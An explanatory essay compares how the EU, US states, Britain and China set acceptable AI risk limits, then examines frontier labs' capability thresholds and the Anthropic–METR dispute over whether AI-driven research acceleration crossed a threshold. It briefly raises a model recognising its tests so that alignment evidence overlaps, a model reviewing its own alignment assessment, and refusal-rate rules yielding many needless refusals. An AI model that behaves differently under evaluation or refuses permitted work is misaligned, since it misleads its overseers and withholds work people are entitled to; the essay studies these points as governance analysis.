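The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public from those models' abilities. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do so. Developers who sign it agree to assess at least four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

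The Code lets each developer write its own acceptance criteria but sets conditions for them. For each risk, the developer normally defines measurable tiers based at least partly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The developer must justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it may release the model only if the risks meet the criteria.

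The developer also has to include a safety margin for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, safeguards that people get round, and improvements in the model after the assessment. Suppose a model falls in the developer's top tier if it completes at least 50% of a set of attacks on well-defended networks, and the developer's model completes 40%. If attackers with better tools could plausibly add 15 percentage points, the model could reach 55%, so it should not pass. The developer proposes both the 50% and the 15 points, which the Code does not specify, and the Commission can question its reasons.

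Following the Code does not give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. According to the Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

### American limits

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework defines "risk tolerance" as the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. The framework is voluntary and does not set a tolerance, because the right level depends on the organisation and the use. The closest it comes to a limit is advising organisations to stop development or deployment if a risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already happening.

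The word "tolerance" suits a company that risks its own money. It fits less well when an employer buys hiring software, because the software's mistakes would harm applicants, who have no part in setting the tolerance.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines which catastrophes count and requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage them, but it does not limit how likely a catastrophe may be. As enacted, it covers incidents in which a frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also arise in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control.

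This definition excludes much of the harm that assessors might expect. The ransomware attacks in the cybercrime study described earlier cost about $0.8 million each. Two thousand of them would cost $1.6 billion, but none would count, because the damage must come from a single incident. An attack also counts as a cyberattack under this definition only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, whereas the EU's Code also covers models that make human attackers more capable. Officials in Sacramento and Brussels could therefore agree on how many attacks a model would cause and still include different attacks in their assessments of its risk.

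The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set its threshold at harm to 100 or more people, so an incident that seriously injured 70 would have met California's threshold but not New York's. The bill was stricter than California's law in another respect, because it prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that moved it closer to California's law and removed the prohibition. Removing it left developers, rather than the state, to decide whether that risk was acceptable.

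*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists New York and Illinois as states with frameworks inspired by California's SB 53. The report describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting government bodies verify their claims. It defends this as a way to collect evidence before writing stricter rules, since acting too early could lock in bad policy and waiting could leave people exposed. The argument is reasonable for risks that produce warning signs, but weaker for a disaster that arrives without any, because the evidence would come from the disaster itself.

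Colorado's 2024 AI law, as enacted, focused on "consequential decisions" about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but legislators postponed it in 2025 while they debated changes. The wrongful rejection of a single tenant could fall under that law, whereas SB 53 does not cover such rejections, however many there are. A state can have both laws, but each reflects which harms its legislators thought needed a law.

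### Britain and China

In its 2023 white paper on AI, the British government set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors. A medical regulator and a financial regulator can therefore judge the same model by different standards. This lets each regulator use what it knows about its sector, but leaves some areas where no regulator is clearly responsible. AISI tests frontier models before and after release but has no power to license them.

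Some of China's limits are numerical. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, and require providers to undergo a security assessment if their services could influence public opinion. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks for providers to check, from discrimination to content that violates "core socialist values". Under this document, providers are to put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

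Suppose the service should refuse 100 out of 10,000 questions. A model exactly at both limits would answer five of those and wrongly refuse 495 of the other 9,900. That is 99 needless refusals for each question it should have refused but answered. A British or American regulator could accept this method but object to the list of what to refuse.

### Two systems under four sets of rules

Consider software that scores call-centre staff on how cheerful they sound, and a frontier model that is very good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

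| | Emotion recognition at work | Frontier model with strong cyber abilities |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | The developer must assess and reduce the risk. Signatories of the Code may release the model only if it meets their own criteria |
| United States | No general federal ban. Illinois requires consent before AI analyses a video interview | California requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be |
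| UK | The employer must justify the use under data protection and equality law | AISI may test the model, but no licence is needed |
| China | Personal data law requires a specific purpose and strict necessity for biometric data, and usually separate consent | A public service may need a security assessment, much of which concerns content |

The evidence on the emotion software is much the same everywhere. Britain's data protection regulator shared the EU's doubts, warning in 2022 that such technology might not work yet, or ever, but Britain did not ban it. Illinois's rule makes sense if a job applicant's consent is meaningful, while the EU's ban is based on the assumption that it often isn't. Researchers could measure how many applicants feel free to refuse, but legislators would still have to decide how free applicants must be for their consent to count.

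Facts matter more for the cyber model. Suppose attackers use it in 1,000 attempts a year on hospitals in each of two countries. Country A's hospitals install security updates within days and have good backups, so 1% of the attempts succeed and each success causes 0.1 deaths on average. Country B's hospitals take months to install updates, so 6% succeed and each success causes 0.5 deaths. The attacks therefore kill one person a year in A and 30 in B. If both governments allow at most five deaths a year, A will approve the model and B will refuse it, although they have the same values. A third country with hospitals like A's but a limit of 0.5 deaths a year would also refuse the model, because its values differ from A's.

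| Difference | Mainly facts or values? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The EU bans emotion software at work, while Illinois accepts consent for video interviews | Values | They disagree about how much an applicant's or worker's consent counts |
| The EU protects call-centre staff but not callers | Mostly values | The software is equally doubtful for both, but staff depend on the employer |
| The EU's Code counts attacks by people with AI help, while California's cyberattack category covers only those without human oversight | Values | They disagree about what a developer should answer for |
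| Country B refuses a cyber model that country A approves | Facts | B has weaker infrastructure and responds more slowly |
| China tests for political content, while Britain has no such test | Values | They disagree about what counts as harm |

Real differences between jurisdictions are rarely purely empirical or purely about values. A government's capacity to respond depends on how much it has chosen to spend on hospital security, and laws can also differ because of lobbying or the order in which legislators took up the issues. Separating the two kinds of difference is still useful because they need different remedies. Country A could change Country B's decision by helping B's hospitals install updates, but that kind of help would not settle the dispute over consent.

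### Common limits or local ones

The case for a common limit is strongest when the harm crosses borders. Suppose a cyber model would prevent 20 deaths a year in the developer's country but cause five there and five in each of nine other countries. A regulator who counts only the developer's country compares 20 deaths prevented with five caused and approves the model, while a regulator for all ten countries compares 20 with 50 and refuses. The other nine countries can ban the model at home, but this does little to protect them, because attackers can use it from abroad.

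Separate limits also give developers a reason to release their models from wherever the rules are loosest. If anyone can download a model, the risk to everyone depends partly on the loosest limit among the countries able to build it. The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that sell there, but not to a criminal in another country who uses a downloaded copy.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by Chinese and foreign contributors, argues that risks from frontier AI spread across borders and that countries need to act jointly rather than separately. It recommends coordinated safety tests that produce comparable evidence, joint checks on whether developers keep their commitments, and shared reports of incidents. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it surveyed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, which suggests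 that joint action is still far off. Countries without such arrangements may not learn when someone has exceeded a common limit, which would make the limit hard to enforce there.

Local limits make more sense when the harm stays where the decision is made. If Illinois lets job applicants consent to having their expressions analysed, nobody in France is worse off. People who disagree about privacy or the power of employers can then live under different rules, and voters can change a local rule more easily than a treaty. A mistaken local rule also applies in only one place, while a mistaken common limit would apply everywhere. Local rules produce evidence too. The Carnegie report expresses the hope that California's experience will inform federal policy, which would be impossible if every state had adopted the same law at the same time.

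Factual differences between countries can also justify different limits on what a model may do, even when the countries set the same limit on harm. If country A adopted a capability threshold strict enough to protect country B's hospitals, A's security teams could not use a model that would help them find and repair flaws. But if the model can be downloaded, A's approval exposes B's hospitals too. A regulator in A that counts foreign victims would have to use B's figure of 30 deaths as well as A's. It could approve access for vetted security teams and refuse to let the developer publish the weights.

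Governments can agree on how to measure a risk without agreeing on how much of it to accept. The Sandia survey found that countries' limits for dangerous cargo differed widely, but researchers could compare them because most were stated as probabilities of death. AI laws seldom include limits like these. If the EU, California and China tested cyber models the same way and reported results in the same units, each could still set its own limit, but a government that accepted more risk than the others would have to do so openly.

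## Who sets the limits for frontier AI

The companies that build frontier AI models mostly decide how much risk is acceptable, because the EU, Britain and California don't limit how likely a model may be to cause a catastrophe. Governments once planned a larger role. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and 27 countries and the EU announced that they would define such thresholds too. Both pledges called for input from a range of trusted actors, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. The Trump administration has since encouraged AI companies to police themselves, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

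### How a capability threshold stands in for a limit on risk

AI companies mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safety measures. They rarely state a limit on the likelihood of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes how these thresholds should follow from a limit on risk. A company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and a measurable sign of protection, such as the share of attacks its safeguards stop. Finally, it works out how much protection each level of danger requires.

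Suppose a company will accept a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that somebody uses its model in an attack that kills 1,000 people. It estimates that, without safeguards, a model able to solve half of a set of hacking tasks would raise that chance to 1 in 200. To cut the risk fiftyfold, back to the accepted level, a model that reaches this capability threshold needs safeguards that stop 98% of attempts.

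A second company might have the same capability threshold but require its safeguards to stop only 90% of attempts. It would then be accepting a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000, five times the first company's, though its managers may never have calculated the figure. Stelling and colleagues argue for stating the limit explicitly, partly because outsiders can object more easily to a written limit and people can see when a company loosens it.

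Companies have good reason to prefer capability thresholds, because they can test a model's abilities but can only guess how many people will attempt an attack. A capability threshold still implies some limit on risk, whether or not the company chose that limit deliberately.

### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set thresholds for several dangers, including biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. Their thresholds for speeding up AI research are useful to compare because the companies measure much the same thing.

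Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the research threshold if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also meets it if its models start to improve twice as fast, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

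OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "high" and "critical". A model reaches "high" if it helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. One way to reach "critical" is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for AI that substantially speeds up progress compared with the past, and another for AI that could replace any team of AI researchers at Google at a comparable cost.

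| Company | What it measures | Stated limit | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether AI could replace its researchers, and how fast its models improve | Replacing all of them, or doubling the pace | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 version |
| OpenAI (2025 version) | How much AI helps researchers, and the time between generations of models | "Critical" at five times the 2024 pace | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group |
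| Google DeepMind (2025 version) | Whether AI could replace research teams, and how fast AI progresses | "Substantially" faster than in the past | An internal governance body |

If AI made a company's models improve three times as fast, the speedup would be well past Anthropic's limit but short of OpenAI's, which is fivefold. Under Google DeepMind's framework, its managers would decide whether a threefold speedup is substantial. None of the companies has published a calculation that links its figure to a probability of harm.

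OpenAI comes closer to a risk threshold by defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of such harm. The definition sets the severity, but whoever judges whether the safeguards are sufficient must decide what likelihood is acceptable.

The people who sign off all work for the company. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, under the October 2024 version staff compiled a report arguing that a model was safely below a threshold and sent it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can reverse a decision. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to keep the company to its public mission. The trust could have requested an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026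 risk report but did not, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz (2026) also notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### What "low" means

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers its models from February to July 2026. Most of its conclusions are expressed in words rather than numbers. According to one commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that an automated filter had had a gap for eleven months. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

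A board that reads that the risk of catastrophe is "low" can't separate the estimate from the limit. The word could mean a 1 in 10,000 chance or a 1 in 100 chance, and it suggests that either would be tolerable.

The ratings also depend on many smaller verbal judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it "very unlikely" that severe, pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed. It bases this on four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and the results of an alignment assessment. Each line of evidence on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

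Weaker pieces of evidence can add up to a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each of two pieces of evidence alone would lower the chance to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Together they lower the odds to 1 to 16, or a chance of about 6%. But if both come from the same tests, and the model recognised those tests, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 20%. A reader needs to know how much the evidence overlaps before accepting the step from "unlikely" to "very unlikely", which is hard to tell from the words alone.

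Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A model may well find gaps in a long argument, but it is a poor independent check on whether similar models are trustworthy.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They scored each one on 65 weighted criteria covering how the company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, reduces them, and governs the process. They adapted the criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

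Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Companies also kept a lot of discretion over drastic steps, saying for example that they "may consider" pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like a chief risk officer's.

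The percentages contain value judgements. Somebody who thinks board oversight matters less than good testing would choose different weights and get different totals. Stelling and most of her colleagues worked at SaferAI, and they took their benchmark from an earlier framework that SaferAI researchers had helped write. The assessment covered written commitments, so a company with careful staff but a vague document would score badly. These objections matter less for the finding about risk tolerance, because readers can check whether a framework contains a limit.

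Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and that outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic has since made this easier to check by linking each recent version on its policy page to a marked-up copy that shows the changes. Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated research between its first two risk reports, and listed the change in the second. Readers still have to judge whether the reason for a change was good.

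The frameworks also have more legal weight than before. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their limits vague, because vague limits are harder to break.

### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic and METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, soon disagreed over Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR had already criticised Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026. In its May 2026 review, METR found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk.

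In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

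In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold of two. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not. METR also thought that describing 1.97 as "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but they suggest different things to a reader who knows the threshold.

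METR also examined what had happened since, using internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic provided from August 12 to October 29. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Most of its team concluded that by October, Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times as fast.

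Part of the evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range covers errors in each AI model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The toxicologists who extrapolated from mice also had to choose between assumptions that fitted their data about equally well but gave different results.

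The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster.

On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. Both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future research.

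### What should the threshold count?

Some of this disagreement is about facts that more data could settle. The rest is about what the threshold should measure and how much proof it should require.

| Question | Fact or choice? | Where it stood in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How fast were Anthropic's models improving? | Fact | METR estimated about twice the earlier pace, but could not rule out much less or more |
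| How much of the increase came from AI? | Fact | METR guessed about 80%, while Anthropic's staff had no consensus |
| How fast will future models improve? | Fact about the future | Anthropic expected enough to meet the threshold but did not publish its forecasts |
| What should the pace be compared with? | Choice | Anthropic's policy includes the fastest extended progress without much help from AI |
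| How likely must it be that the threshold has been crossed? | Choice | METR called a crossing by July plausible, but most researchers leaned against it |
| Should expected progress count? | Choice | Anthropic's policy says yes |

Whether progress has doubled can depend on the baseline. Suppose that before AI helped much, a company's models gained an average of 10 points a year on some scale, and 12 points a year in the fastest sustained period. If they now gain 20 points a year, that is double the average but only 1.67 times the fastest earlier pace. METR noted that Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

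A threshold set at a doubling of the pace of progress could also count either all progress or only AI's contribution. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be 1.2 times the old pace. AI has therefore made research 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67, times as fast as it would otherwise be, so the threshold is met only if all progress counts. Counting all progress is better if the worry is that safety work can't keep up, whatever the cause, while counting only AI's contribution is better if the worry is that AI will improve itself faster and faster.

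A company could also measure something other than models' abilities. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why this figure can be so much larger than two. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence.

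Better models come partly from better methods and partly from more computing power. Cotra argues that if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. The pace of new methods then grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. She thinks the figure is now nearer ten, because the easiest ideas have already been found. A threshold of doubled productivity would therefore be met long before a threshold of doubled progress, and Anthropic's policy explicitly distinguishes the two.

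Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Someone could accept her reading of the evidence and still want more certainty before declaring a crossing. Suppose the chance of a crossing in July was 40%. The cut-off formula from the clinic example implies that Anthropic should have declared one if it considered a missed crossing more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm would have meant starting some safety measures early, which seems a modest burden, so a 40% chance was probably enough to justify declaring a crossing.

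The case for counting expected progress is also strong. Suppose research doubles its pace in January, the trend takes six months to show in test results, and the company then needs four months to strengthen its security. It will be ready in November, ten months late. Anthropic admitted in its investor documents that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic did not state in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A company with this rule could declare a crossing early to look cautious, or put one off by forecasting slower progress.

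Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy sets out plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and do more research on security. It also recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to taking alone. The threshold is an early warning, which helps explain how METR could think a crossing plausible and still rate the risk as low. METR and Anthropic disagreed more about whether the threshold had been crossed than about how much danger there was.

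### The case for regulators

Somebody outside the company could set the limit instead. The main argument for this is that other people bear most of the harm. Suppose releasing a model would benefit society by $5 billion a year, of which the developer keeps $2 billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, twice the benefit. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $1 trillion, its expected loss is only $1 billion a year, so even careful, honest managers could find it profitable to release a model that makes society worse off.

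Competition adds to the problem. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's first investor filing, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not automate its research. Its threshold for automated research therefore limits work that it thinks its business depends on. Anthropic also does not plan to slow down alone. A regulator could apply the same limit to every developer under its authority, so none would lose customers to a less careful rival under the same regulator.

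Some developers accept part of this argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and he proposes principles for legislation.

### The case for companies

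Companies know far more about their models than any regulator does. Anthropic could compare unreleased models with each other, while METR needed an invitation and 11 weeks to form a view. Companies can also change their rules quickly. Anthropic put three versions of its policy into effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. If a legislature had written one of that year's hacking or research tests into law, the test might have become too easy for models before the law took effect.

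Regulators have incentives too. People blame them for a disaster they allowed but seldom notice a cure that arrived late because they blocked a model, so regulators may favor a strict limit. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may instead set a loose one.

Companies' knowledge of their own models is a good reason for them to do much of the estimating, but a weaker reason for them to decide how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's engineers know better than anyone how fast their models are improving, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk other people should have to bear for that improvement. A government could also obtain the companies' information by law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see METR's full report.

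The argument about speed applies to tests more than to limits on harm. A nuclear regulator can keep the same limit on deaths while engineers change reactor designs. A limit on harm would be harder to apply to AI, because estimates for rare catastrophes cover such a wide range that a model could be far above or far below it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* makes this point, but still recommends limits with safety margins, and setting good thresholds now rather than waiting for perfect ones.

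A regulator could decide how much harm is tolerable and how sure a developer must be of staying within that limit. Each developer could then propose tests and capability thresholds to meet this standard, and an independent evaluator would check whether they do. In the earlier example, the regulator would set the 1 in 10,000 limit, the developer would propose the 50% score and the 98% protection, and the evaluator would check whether these keep the risk below the limit.

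Outside evaluation works only if the evaluator is free to publish what it finds. For their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR accepted terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, though Anthropic made no redactions. For METR's November reports, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. Those terms are better, but a regulator would need to see the evidence behind the redactions.

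### Asking experts and the public

Regulators also need a way to choose a limit, and expert panels can help with part of this. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts to judge 27 ways of reducing large-scale risks from AI. The experts' fields ranged from AI safety and critical infrastructure to discrimination and weapons of mass destruction. In every risk area, more than 60% of the experts agreed on three measures: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release.

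These answers are evidence about what works, but they don't establish how much risk should remain once a company has taken all three measures. Expertise in biology or computer security doesn't give someone a better claim to decide that than the people exposed to the risk have.

Researchers can survey those people directly. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, showed 499 people different rates of traffic accidents and asked whether they would accept them. Some people judged human-driven cars and others judged self-driving ones. For the same share of people to accept both, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe. Half the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than the current risk on the roads.

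Those two results would produce very different limits. If human drivers cause two injury crashes per million miles, as in the earlier example, a fivefold improvement would set the limit at 0.4 and a hundredfold improvement would set it at 0.02. A robotaxi with a rate of 0.36 would meet the first limit but have 18 times the rate allowed by the second. The survey measured both attitudes, but a regulator has to decide whether to base the limit on what people will tolerate or on what they would be comfortable with.

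Catastrophes are harder to ask about, because few people have a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in 10,000. Even with perfect answers, a regulator would have to combine them. Suppose 1,000 people state the highest yearly chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for the benefits of AI:

| Highest yearly chance they would accept | People |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
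| 1 in a million | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 100 | 200 |

The median answer is 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 500, which is 2,000 times higher, because the 200 people who accept the most risk pull it up. If three-quarters of the public must support a limit, no risk is allowed, since only 700 people would accept even 1 in a million. A regulator who says the limit "reflects public opinion" has therefore made a further value judgement by choosing how to combine the answers.

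Deliberation lets people hear the evidence and each other's reasons before they answer, much as *Understanding Risk* recommended in 1996. It can also change which harms are considered. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, covered deliberate misuse of dangerous abilities in its November 2024 draft. The Berkeley researchers held a roundtable that month and an online workshop in December with people from universities, companies, civil society and government. Partly in response, they widened the final version to include harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. More testing of models would not have prompted these additions, because the participants' objection was about which harms deserved a limit.

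The researchers brought together mostly professionals who knew the subject. A panel chosen by lottery would represent the public better, but it would need more time to learn and could depend heavily on whoever explained the evidence. If a developer explained it, the panel might hear "less than two" when "roughly two" would have been more informative.
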